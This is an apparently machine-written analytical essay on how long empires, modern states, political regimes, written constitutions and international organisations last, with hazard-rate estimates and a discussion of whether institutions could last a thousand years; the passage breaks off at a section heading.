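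The data are much better evidence of how far ordinary empires fall short. Ciliberti's empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, with one ending for every 298 of those years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the hazard would have to be about 32 times lower, and for ten thousand years about 320 times lower. Disputes over dates and dynasties can't account for a difference this large. Even if the empires had lasted 2,000 years on average, the hazard would still be nearly five times too high for the thousand-year standard.

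### Why states fall

*The vulnerability of aging states* treats conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts as immediate causes of a state's end, and examines what makes a state less able to withstand them. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions. A list of how long states lasted can't show which of these was responsible, and Kemp says the causes of each ending still need to be added to MOROS.

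The archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave one of the best-known explanations of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, rules and specialists. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually the whole structure takes more to maintain than it is worth, leaving little in reserve for a drought or an invasion. The idea is plausible, but Ciliberti complains that most work on collapse gives one or more examples that fit a theory well, without testing it on data from many periods and regions.

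Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, try to express Tainter's theory mathematically. They describe an empire's area *x* by

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt)),

where *r* is its natural rate of expansion and *t* is the time since its peak. Before the peak, *t* is negative, so the bracket is positive and the empire grows. After the peak, the exponential term is greater than 1 and the empire shrinks. They call this term the "chronophage", or time-eater, and interpret it as the accumulating burden of administration and coordination. The constant α is the rate at which the burden grows.

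The curve closely follows the areas of 14 empires, including the British, Mongol and Mughal empires and Nazi Germany. To support their interpretation, Roman and colleagues compare α with historical records. Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. They estimate this growth at 5–7% a year, and the fitted α for Britain is about 7%. For the Qing dynasty they use government spending, and for Nazi Germany the square root of GDP. Using a different measure for each empire makes it easier to find one that matches. Some of the other fitted values make little sense as growth rates of administrative burden. The burden would take about 1,300 years to double in the Islamic Caliphate, but would grow about 3,000-fold every year in Imperial Japan.

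The close fit is also poor evidence that empires must decline. All 14 had already lost their territory, so the sample could not have included an empire that avoided decline, and the equation makes decline inevitable whenever α is positive. Roman and colleagues left out Rome, Byzantium, the Ottoman Empire and several others because their histories did not match the model's assumptions. The Byzantines and Ottomans, for example, had repeatedly reorganised their institutions. These empires lasted unusually long, so they are among the most useful to study for anyone trying to prevent decline. Tim Lenton, another co-author of the ageing study, told Washington State University that some past societies had survived crises and lasted much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process".

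It is also unclear whether empires usually decline gradually. Roman and colleagues smoothed out some abrupt losses, such as the Mongol Empire's drop from 24 to 11 million square kilometres between 1309 and 1310, because they thought these came from how historians had recorded the data. Ciliberti, who measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed at full size until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank first. He infers that large empires are more likely to fall to a rare external shock, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a burden slowly wears them down.

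Demographic-structural theory, which the historian Peter Turchin helped to develop, gives a larger role to competition within the elite. As the population grows, more people compete for a limited number of elite positions. Those who miss out may turn against the state, and the resulting crises recur every century or every few centuries. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of Old World states that includes this mechanism. In the simulation, small independent states that start with low populations last about 500 years, while their successors, which start with larger populations, last about 200. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest.

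A lifetime of 200 years is close to the historical average, but the simulation shows only that the theory could explain it, because every farming state in the model is subject to this kind of collapse. The largest simulated empires had few rivals able to conquer them, yet all collapsed from within. If the theory is right, a world government would still have to prevent internal collapse, even with no rivals.

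Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) puts more weight on inequality and on elites who extract wealth from everyone else. According to *The People's History of Collapse*, a post on the EA Forum, he argues that inequality makes societies fragile and that democratic participation makes them more resilient. Lawson and Oak (2014) offer a possible mechanism in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, which models factions choosing between accepting the political status quo and mounting a costly rebellion. In the model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up, so a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful.

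Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested only how much their results depended on the model's assumptions. There is some evidence that very unequal states fell. Resilience quotes a calculation that the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the theoretical maximum of wealth inequality. But many states that lasted for centuries were also very unequal. A proper test would compare inequality in states that fell and in states of the same age that survived, but MOROS does not yet contain the data for it.

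## Modern states and political regimes since 1800

The records of states since 1816 are much fuller than those of ancient empires. They show that until 1945, when conquest became rare, states ended about as often as premodern empires had. The political regimes inside states have kept changing.

### State death since 1816

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. A state can therefore die without any change to its borders. Fazal says that some occupations, such as those after the US invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, qualify as violent deaths, although the United States did not want the territory. According to anonymous study notes on her 2004 paper, her list covers states that have at least 500,000 people and are recognized by other states. A state can die through conquest, long occupation,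 merger into a federation or break-up, and she counts one that later regains independence as a new state.

The study notes give 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. Fazal's book *State Death* (2007) has a higher count. According to Kinstler's Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות* (2026), it lists 66 deaths among 207 states by 2000, most of them violent. (Kinstler says that all 207 existed in 1816, but this must be the total for the whole period, because there were far fewer states then.)

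Fazal reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. With some 65 states, each had roughly a 1 in 195 chance of disappearing in a given year. The annual rate at which premodern empires ended was about 1 in 220 in Arbesman's list and 1 in 298 in Ciliberti's, so railways, mass armies and modern bureaucracies had not made states noticeably safer.

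Fazal found in 2004 that violent state death "virtually ceases after 1945". According to the study notes, the hazard of violent death after that date was about 6% of its earlier level. Applying this reduction to a rate of 1 in 195 per year gives a rough estimate of 1 in 3,250 per year, which is still nearly three times too high for a state to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

It also leaves out peaceful endings. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990, and Czechoslovakia split in two at the end of 1992. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Correlates of War, the project whose list of states Fazal adapted, gives the Soviet Union and Russia the same country code, so a researcher using that list would not count the Soviet breakup as a state death.

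The older lists also miss many states. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* identifies 363 states, 100 of them entirely absent from earlier data. By its count, the number of states fell from 134 in 1816 to a low in 1912 and has grown since 1945. Butcher (2025), describing a newer data set, says that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, once researchers fill the gaps in the data for Africa and Asia. European colonisers then destroyed many of these states. According to Kinstler, Fazal herself notes that counting indigenous nations would show far more state deaths in North America and Australia. The true hazard before 1945 was therefore probably higher than 1 in 195, and the later fall even steeper.

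Strength seems to have protected states less than one might expect. Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were about 2.4 times as likely as others to die violently, according to the study notes. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first. Lemke, who uses a much wider definition of a state, found that strength was unrelated to state death and that states victorious in conflict did not survive longer.

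Fazal reports that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of their return. But this could take more than a century. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and it did not regain independence until 1918.

### Why conquest became rare

Fazal's main explanation is a norm against taking another state's territory by force. Governments wrote it into the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919, the Kellogg–Briand Pact in 1928 and the UN Charter. Some obey it because they want no more land, some because they benefit from stable borders, and others because they fear punishment. If the norm is what protects states, the protection will last only as long as governments are willing to punish violations. Fazal points out that norms can disappear, as duelling did.

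American power is a closely related explanation. In *State Death*, Fazal argues that the United States imposed the norm on others and that violent state death could become common again if US power or preferences changed. On this account, the safety of small states depends on the United States, whose dominance may last no longer than that of earlier empires.

Nuclear weapons gave the great powers another reason to avoid war. They are an awkward way to keep the world safe in the long term, since a single failure of deterrence could cause the kind of catastrophe that lasting institutions are supposed to prevent. They can also protect a state that invades another. A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but no such coalition formed to expel nuclear-armed Russia from Ukraine after the invasion of 2022.

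Land may also have become less worth fighting for. Trade gives countries access to foreign resources without conquest, and industry and services have made wealth less dependent on territory. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, expects this reason for peace to persist unless the sources of economic growth and military power change dramatically. He mentions climate change as a possible threat, because it could change where good farmland and drinkable water are found. Over a thousand years, the economy is very likely to change dramatically at least once.

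These explanations are hard to tell apart because several of the supposed causes appeared or grew stronger at about the same time, and there is only one world to observe. Some evidence suggests that the norm is not the only cause. *Taking Territory*, by the political scientist Dan Altman, shows that large conquests have waned since 1945 but small, targeted seizures have persisted, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). A strong norm should have discouraged both, so the pattern makes more sense if states mainly want to avoid large wars.

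The norm may also preserve states that barely function. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that when borders are fixed, the leaders of weak states don't have to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army. Some of the improvement since 1945 is therefore only in the formal survival of states.

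### Whether the norm is weakening

Several recent writers think the norm against conquest is weakening. In *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025), Fazal describes it as "now crumbling" and warns that other powers may be tempted into wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly with international recognition. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) point to President Trump's threats to use force to pursue territorial claims. The law professor Monica Hakimi argues in an interview with Columbia Law School that the ban on annexation is at systemic risk because fewer people now expect the United States to defend existing borders.

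Schultz is less alarmed and estimates that 80% of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, or 7%, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past two decades. Once a border has been peaceful for twenty years, new disputes are extremely rare. He concludes that existing conflicts may well get worse, but that widespread new disputes over settled borders are the least likely outcome.

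His figures on the age of borders look like a Lindy effect. He gives reasons to think that borders grow stronger with age, such as the trade and joint institutions that build up around them. But some of the effect may come from sorting, as with the fragile and robust governments described earlier, because the borders that stay quiet for decades include many that nobody much wanted to move. In either case, his estimate concerns disputes between neighbours in today's conditions. He also notes that forcible border changes before 1945 came in clusters, especially around the two world wars. A long quiet period between those clusters would also have looked reassuring, even though more changes followed.

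### A model of regime change

A state can outlive many regimes. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) uses the POLITY2 index to estimate how long regimes last. The index gives each country a yearly score from 1800 to 2018, on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). The score depends on how openly and competitively a country chooses its leaders, how much others can constrain them, and how freely people can take part in politics.

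Klimm treats these scores as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of moving to each possible score next year depend only on this year's score. He counts how often countries moved from each score *i* to each score *j* and estimates the probability as

p_ij = (n_ij + 1/21)/(n_i + 1),

where n_ij is the number of observed moves from *i* to *j* and n_i is the number of observed moves from *i* to any score, including staying put. The added 1/21 gives a small probability to moves that nobody has yet observed.

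Most countries keep the same score from one year to the next. A full autocracy has a 97.5% chance of staying at −10, while a country at 0, in the middle of the scale, has about a 78% chance of staying there. Small moves are usually more likely than large ones. For example, a country at −9 has a 1.9% chance of moving to −8 in a year and a 0.2% chance of jumping to +10.

Klimm then simulated 100,000 countries that started at +10, moving each one up or down the scale every year according to these probabilities until its score fell below zero. This took a median of 244 years and a mean of 337. He did the same for autocracies that started at −10, which took a median of 69 years and a mean of 84 to rise above zero.

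| Starting regime | Ends when score is | Median lifetime | Mean lifetime | Fewer than 1% left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy (+10) | below 0 | 244 years | 337 years | 1,450 years |
| Full autocracy (−10) | above 0 | 69 years | 84 years | 287 years |

Under these generous definitions, a democracy that declines from +10 to +1 still counts as surviving, and so does an autocracy in which one dictator overthrows another.

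### Why 244 years is an extrapolation

The data cover 219 years, so no country in them could have remained a democracy for 244 years. The average country's record is only 89 years long. Klimm gets his longer lifetimes by assuming that the yearly probabilities stay the same throughout the simulation.

He did test whether a country's earlier scores help to predict its next one. He compared models that use between one and seven years of past scores, and the one-year model fit best. This is reasonable evidence that the few years before the latest score don't help to predict the next one, but it can't rule out a slow change over centuries, such as democracies becoming more or less secure as they age.

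If full democracies had a constant hazard and Klimm's mean lifespan of 337 years, about 77% of them would last at least 89 years. Weibull curves with a falling or rising hazard can match that 77% exactly and still give very different survival rates beyond 89 years, so estimates of longer-term survival are very uncertain.

| Hazard | Last 89 years | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
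|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (*s* = 0.7) | 77% | 353 years | 24% |
| Constant (*s* = 1) | 77% | 234 years | 5% |
| Rising (*s* = 1.5) | 77% | 169 years | about 1 in 21,000 |

Klimm warns that his figures indicate only orders of magnitude. He thinks the data probably exaggerate the chance of countries becoming more democratic, because the past two centuries were unusually good for democracy, most likely thanks to rising incomes. His model also treats countries as independent, although many European democracies fell together in the 1930s, as did many communist regimes around 1990. And it gives Switzerland and Iran the same chances whenever they have the same score. If some countries are much better at sustaining democracy than others, a few democracies could last far longer than the model implies, while many new ones would fail sooner.

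### Rich democracies and short-lived dictatorships

Income is one of the differences that Klimm leaves out. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and colleagues studied regimes in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They found that a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 had a 12% chance of ending in any given year, which implies an average lifetime of about eight years. The chance fell to 6% between $1,000 and $2,000, 3% between $2,000 and $4,000, and 1% between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy had ended in a country richer than Argentina was shortly before its coup of 1976, when its income per head was $6,055. (These are dollars at 1985 prices, adjusted for the cost of living.)

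Przeworski and colleagues went beyond the evidence when they concluded that democracies above this level could be expected to live forever. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), count 32 democracies that spent a total of 736 years above the threshold without a failure. By the 3/N rule, the annual risk of failure could still have been as high as 1 in 245. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. Hungary is well above the threshold and never had a coup, but its elected government gradually weakened the courts and the press. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy.

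V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. Klimm's model, which uses a different scale, projects that the share of autocracies will rise until 2063, so another 20 years of democratic decline would not contradict it.

Individual dictatorships are less durable than Klimm's figure of 69 years suggests. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz tracked 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They count each ruling group as a separate regime and report that about half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another. A country can therefore remain an autocracy for generations while its rulers, and perhaps their willingness to honour earlier commitments, change several times.

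### From eighty years to a thousand

The nearly two hundred states that exist today are not independent trials, because they all depend on the same peace between great powers. That peace is a single trial that has lasted 81 years, so by the 3/N rule its annual chance of collapse could be as high as 1 in 27.

Even a small yearly chance of the peace ending would make a large difference over a millennium. If states continued to die violently at a rate of about 1 in 3,250 per year and nothing else ended them, a typical state would have about a 74% chance of lasting another thousand years. If instead the peace had a 1% chance of ending each year, and the old hazard of 1 in 195 then returned for good, that chance would be about 1%. Eighty-one years of peace would be unsurprising in either case.

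## Written constitutions

A government founded to keep existential risk low would probably have a written constitution, since that is the usual way for one generation to bind later ones. But about half of the world's constitutions have lasted less than 20 years, often ending while the state survived.

### The census

The main evidence comes from the Comparative Constitutions Project, which Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg founded in 2005. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to list every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted a document or set of documents if it was called a constitution, fundamental law or basic law, if it declared itself the highest law, or if it set up or suspended an executive or a legislature. About 90% of the texts qualify by name. The list leaves out the United Kingdom.

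One study found 792 constitutional systems, of which 192 were still in force, 518 had been replaced, and 82 had been formally suspended. A constitution reinstated after a suspension counted as a new system.

A constitution counts as amended if the people changing it follow its own amendment procedure, and as replaced if they ignore it. By this test, the United States Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the founders ignored the Articles' amendment procedure. The test can mislead about how much has changed. South Korea has overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result new. But replacements generally change much more than amendments do. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and its predecessor, compared with 0.98 between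 an amended constitution and its earlier version.

A correlation of 0.53 still means that a good deal passes from one constitution to the next. A ban on some dangerous technology could outlive the constitution that first contained it, but the census would not show this, or whether everyone ignored the ban. Mexico's constitution dates from 1917, but Elkins and colleagues say it did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s.

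### Which average is right

The project's figures for how long constitutions last range from 15 to 19 years, and one publisher's page gives nine. In an October 2006 draft of their paper, Elkins and colleagues reported a mean of 14.9 years and a median of eight for 736 constitutions. By April 2007 the mean was 16 years for about 760 constitutions, according to the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007). The July 2007 version of the paper gives a mean of 17 years and estimates that half of all constitutions end by age 18.

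The figure of 19 years comes from the book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). It is a median, so only half of constitutions last longer. Cambridge University Press's page for the book has the same sentence but with "nine years", which is almost certainly an error for nineteen.

The 56 extra constitutions can't explain the jump in the median from eight years to 18. The draft probably didn't account for constitutions still in force, whereas the later paper used the Kaplan–Meier method, which does. The mean of 17 years also looks too low. In the 2007 survival curve, half of constitutions have ended by age 18 and 19% are still in force at age 50. Even if all the survivors ended at 50, the mean would be over 20 years. The median of 19 years is the best single figure.

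The census counts each constitution separately, so countries that replace theirs often make up more of it. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions and Haiti 24, together about 7% of the census, while the United States contributes one. Lifespans also vary widely by region. The 2007 paper gives means of about 10 years for Africa, 12 for Latin America and 32 for Western Europe.

### Risk at different ages

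In the 2007 paper, about 7% of constitutions end within two years. The hazard then peaks twice, at around 10 and 35 years, and begins a lasting decline only near 50. The book has a simpler curve, which Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, quotes as peaking at 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age 15 and falling to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50.

These hazards are too low to fit the book's median. If the hazard never rose above 2.7% a year, it would take at least 25 years for half of constitutions to end. The curve may be heavily smoothed, so its shape is probably more reliable than the exact hazard values.

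Assuming a constant hazard gives a simple first estimate of long-term survival. A median lifespan of 19 years implies a hazard of about 3.6% a year, so the share of constitutions surviving after *t* years is 0.5^(t/19). The table compares this estimate with a more realistic curve, which uses the 2007 paper's figure of 19% surviving to age 50 and applies the book's 2% annual hazard after that.

| Age | Constant hazard, median 19 years | 19% left at 50, then 2% a year |
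|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 19% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 7% |
| 200 | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 7 × 10^15 | about 1 in a billion |

So a new constitution's chance of reaching 100 years is more like 7% than 2.6%. The lower rows depend on the hazard staying at 2%, but Elkins and colleagues had too few constitutions older than 50 years to estimate the hazard beyond that age.

### Constitutions more than a century old

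*Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (Jones, 2025) lists the ages of constitutions in force in Western Europe, North America, Oceania, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Apart from the United Kingdom's, which Jones dates from 1689, the only ones over 200 years old are those of the United States (1789), Norway (1814) and the Netherlands (1814). Another eight are over 100 years old: those of Belgium, New Zealand, Canada, Luxembourg, Tonga, Australia, Mexico and Liechtenstein. Jones does not cover Africa, Asia or Eastern Europe, which have few if any constitutions that have been continuously in force for that long.

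Some of these ages are debatable. New Zealand's constitution is a collection of documents, and in 1986 its parliament ended the legal effect of the oldest, an act of 1852. Argentina still uses a text from 1853 and Austria one from 1920, but Jones counts from when they were restored because both were out of force for years.

These old constitutions suggest that the hazard keeps falling after age 50. The eleven have lasted a total of about 730 years past age 100. At least four others passed 100 before they ended (Sweden's at 165, Liberia's at 132, Switzerland's at 125 and Colombia's at 105), which brings the total to about 850 years. At a hazard of 2% a year, about 17 constitutions would have ended in that time. If only those four did, the hazard was about 1 in 210 a year, close to the rate at which premodern empires ended.

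If that hazard applies from age 100 onwards, a new constitution's chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 1,000. The data therefore leave the exact chance very uncertain, but even the oldest constitutions end at about 45 times the rate that would give a 90% chance of lasting that long.

Age itself may have strengthened these constitutions, as people came to know and respect them. But most of the eleven countries are rich and have had few coups, so this may be another case of sorting.

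### Whether constitutions are lasting longer

The 2007 paper found shorter lifespans in the twentieth century, averaging 21 years up to the First World War and 12 afterwards. After allowing for other risks, the hazard since 1945 was 72% higher than before 1919. Jones finds the opposite in the regions he studied. France's 13 constitutions before the Second World War lasted 12 years on average, and it has had only two since. In Latin America and the Caribbean, he gives a mean of 18 years for pre-war constitutions and 31 for post-war ones. (His mean for the whole region is 15, which is impossible if 18 and 31 are ordinary averages, so they are probably averages of each country's average.) Both findings could be true if the short-lived constitutions since 1945 were mostly in the regions he left out.

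In April 2026, the Comparative Constitutions Project extended its census to the end of 2025. Its *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* reports new constitutions in Tunisia (2022), Gabon and Togo (2024) and Guinea (2025), as well as 74 amendments. Syria suspended its constitution in 2025 and adopted an interim charter, which brings the number of countries with a new or interim constitution in 2024 and 2025 to four. At a hazard of 3.6%, about seven of some 190 constitutions would end each year, so four in two years is low, but two years are too few to show a trend. More replacements may follow. Kazakhstan's reform commission produced a draft constitution in 2026, which HeinOnline's *Tracking Constitutional Change Around the World* (2026) lists alongside the existing 1995 text. ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* reports that a new constitution was high on the agenda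 in Turkey and Venezuela in 2025.

### Inclusion, flexibility and specificity

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The leader can obey the constitution, amend it legally, or discard it. A constitution is more likely to survive if others would resist a violation, and a written text helps them by making clear what counts as one. It is also more likely to survive if it is easy to amend, because the leader then has less reason to discard it.

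In 1937, Brazil's three-year-old constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void and issued another. More recently, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their legislatures to amend term limits, and the constitutions survived.

To measure what protects constitutions, the 2007 paper used a Weibull survival model of the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

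Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that changes with age, and each *x* is a risk factor. A one-unit rise in *x* multiplies the hazard by e^β, the hazard ratio. The model covers 12,454 country-years in 185 countries, with 571 replacements. A coup multiplies the hazard by 2.2 and defeat in war by 1.5. Each new constitution in a neighbouring country within the past five years raises the hazard by 12%.

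The book identifies three features of design that protect a constitution. *Inclusion* is how widely people take part in writing and approving it, *flexibility* is how easily it can adapt, and *specificity* is how much detail it contains and how many subjects it covers. The 2007 model measured them like this:

| Feature | Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Approval by referendum or an elected convention | Longer life in democracies, but not in autocracies |
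| Inclusion | Move towards democracy around the time of adoption | Hazard 4% lower per point on the democracy scale |
| Flexibility | Ease of amendment | 70% chance of reaching age 50 if easy, 13% if hard |
| Flexibility | A court with power to review laws against the constitution | Hazard 43% lower |
| Specificity | Length in words | Hazard 74% lower for the longest text than for the shortest |

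"Easy" and "hard" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average. Elkins and colleagues estimated how the formal procedure, such as the required majority and the number of bodies involved, affects the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then calculated that chance for each constitution with everything else held at its average. They used this estimate instead of a count of amendments because whatever leads a country to amend its constitution may also lead it to replace it. They did not adjust the standard errors for the extra estimation step, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

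The gap between 70% and 13% implies that the hazard under an easy procedure is less than a fifth of that under a hard one. Elkins and colleagues give a more modest summary in the book's sixth chapter, *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, where they say that the effect of design on mortality is almost as large as the 39% reduction in motorcycle deaths from wearing helmets.

The result for specificity was surprising because in 2007 Elkins and colleagues had expected long constitutions to be less adaptable and so to end sooner. The book, which also measures scope by the share of 70 major topics that a constitution covers, offers reasons why they might last longer. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman 2014) lists among these reasons that detail settles disputes in advance and that people who have worked hard on a bargain are less willing to abandon it. These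 explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

### The United States as an outlier

The US Constitution is brief and hard to amend, and a small group wrote it in private. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, another chapter of the book, Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117. On their model it should have ended long ago, and they advise against copying it to make a constitution last. Judges have adapted it by interpretation, which partly makes up for the difficulty of amending it.

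New Hampshire's state constitution of 1784 is older still and fits the theory better. According to Friedman, voters rejected several drafts before approving one, and the text required a convention to revise it every seven years. The state's first constitution, from 1776, was little more than an outline with no means of amendment, and lasted eight years. But its framers meant it to serve only until the war with Britain ended, so it would probably have been short-lived whatever its design. Friedman calls the comparison anecdotal.

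### Durable texts or durable countries

The main objection to the findings on design is that trust between a country's main groups may explain both the design of its constitution and how long it lasts. Groups that already trust each other can hold an open convention, agree on details and allow easy amendment, because none of them fears how the others will use it. If the constitution lasts because of that trust, a divided country that copied the text would gain little.

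The model tries to deal with this by including wealth, ethnic diversity, democracy and the age of the state, but it cannot include trust or other causes for which no data go back to 1789. Friedman reports that another of the book's risk factors, how long a country's earlier constitutions lasted, is correlated with a constitution's stability. This supports the objection because it suggests that something about the country persists from one constitution to the next.

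Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, added older causes to the same model. They found that geography, population diversity and a country's history affect the risk of failure beyond the effects of design and current conditions. This makes design less likely to explain most of the difference between countries, but does not show that design has no effect. The best test would compare similar countries that ended up with different amendment rules more or less by accident, but such cases are rare.

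### Unamendable clauses

Some constitutions forbid amending certain clauses, or any of the text for a time. A founder might use such a ban to try to make a safety rule last for millennia, but it would probably make the constitution more likely to be replaced, at least when it blocks something a powerful group wants. The evidence for this is indirect, because the 2007 model links difficulty of amendment to shorter constitutional lifespans but has no separate estimate for bans on amendment.

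Bans on constitutional amendment have had different results in different countries. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 banned all amendment until 1838, but the country adopted a new constitution in 1831. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity and the federal system from any amendment, and is still in force. Honduras's constitution of 1982 barred any change to its one-term limit for presidents. The country's Supreme Court set the limit aside in 2015, but the rest of the constitution remains in force. One reason Germany's ban has caused less trouble than Bolivia's may be that it leaves most of the text open to change.

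Flexibility can also make it easier to remove important rules. The Latin American presidents who amended their term limits kept their constitutions in force by removing a restraint on themselves. A founder who cares about one particular rule therefore faces a trade-off. If the rule is easy to amend, the constitution may outlast it, but if nobody can amend the rule, a government that wants to remove it may replace the whole constitution. A ban on amendment cannot prevent this by itself, because it depends on people to enforce it (or perhaps, as some writers expect, on advanced AI).

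### Jefferson and Madison on binding later generations

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no right to govern them. He used European life tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead after 19 years. The book's conclusion notes that, by coincidence, constitutions have typically lasted 19 years too.

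Jefferson anticipated the objection that each generation can repeal whatever it dislikes. He answered that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because factions and corrupt legislators can block repeal.

Madison replied in February 1790 that a government which had to be renewed so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each expiry would stir up factions and risk a period with no government. He also argued that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may owe something in return. Finally, he thought it fair to assume that people consent to a law they do not repeal. Jefferson's point that repeal is difficult is a good answer to this last argument, but not to the others.

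Elkins and colleagues mostly side with Madison. They argue that institutions need time to become established and that citizens need time to learn what their constitution forbids. In their data, long-lived constitutions are correlated with stable democracy, and France is one of the few countries to have stayed democratic while replacing its constitution periodically. They add that this correlation does not establish causation, and they report some signs that periodic replacement has benefits.

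Neither Jefferson nor Madison was writing about human extinction, but a rule that prevents it has an unusually strong claim under Madison's second argument, because later generations would owe their existence to it. Jefferson could reply that those generations would have every reason to adopt it again, but they would have to do so every time. If the rule expired every 19 years, it would need 52 renewals in a thousand years. If each renewal had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 52 would succeed would be about 59%. Raising that to 90% would require a 99.8% chance for each renewal.

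## International organisations

A constitution binds only one country, but a pandemic or a nuclear war would cross borders, so international organisations would have to do some of the work of keeping existential risk low. These organisations typically last longer than constitutions, though wars have ended many of them at once.

### How many have ended

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ended by 2015. She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. She left out bodies that other international organisations had set up.

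She recorded how each organisation ended. In 61 cases a successor took over, and in 40 the organisation merged with another or became part of it. Members dissolved 58 outright, and the founding treaties of four expired. Another 48 fell into disuse, which she assumed when an organisation had shown no activity for ten years. She could not establish how the rest ended. Nearly half of the dead organisations passed at least some of their work to another body. If those cases count as survival, the share that ended falls from 39% to about 20%.

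The defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure excludes organisations that still exist. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) accounted for these survivors in a sample of 150 organisations and found a median lifetime of about 65 years, more than three times the median for constitutions. The true figure may be a little lower, because Debre and Dijkstra added some prominent organisations, such as the United Nations and NATO, to an otherwise random sample.

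### Waves of deaths

*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) finds that the death rate of these organisations rises sharply when the balance of power between states shifts. The table shows roughly what share of organisations ended in each of five periods of about a decade. Technical organisations are those that set standards or do scientific work.

| Period | All | Non-technical | Technical | Under ten years old |
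|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 35% | 46% | 11% | 35% |
| 1929–1938 | 22% | 24% | 29% | 26% |
| 1939–1949 | 27% | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| 1979–1988 | 6% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| 1989–1998 | 18% | 18% | 9% | 10% |

She offers two explanations. Newly powerful states may abandon organisations that favoured their rivals, or a crisis may leave all members with less use for an organisation. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an anti-communist alliance, lost its purpose when the United States and China improved relations in the 1970s. Technical organisations did worse than others only in the Great Depression, perhaps because they ran out of money.

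Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also argues that young organisations are especially vulnerable in a crisis. The Second World War fits this well, but young organisations died at the same rate as the rest in the First World War and at a lower rate at the end of the Cold War.

As with forcible border changes, a quiet period can mislead. The figures for 1979–1988 alone give an annual hazard of about 0.6%, compared with about 3% for 1939–1949.

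### Age, membership and mandate

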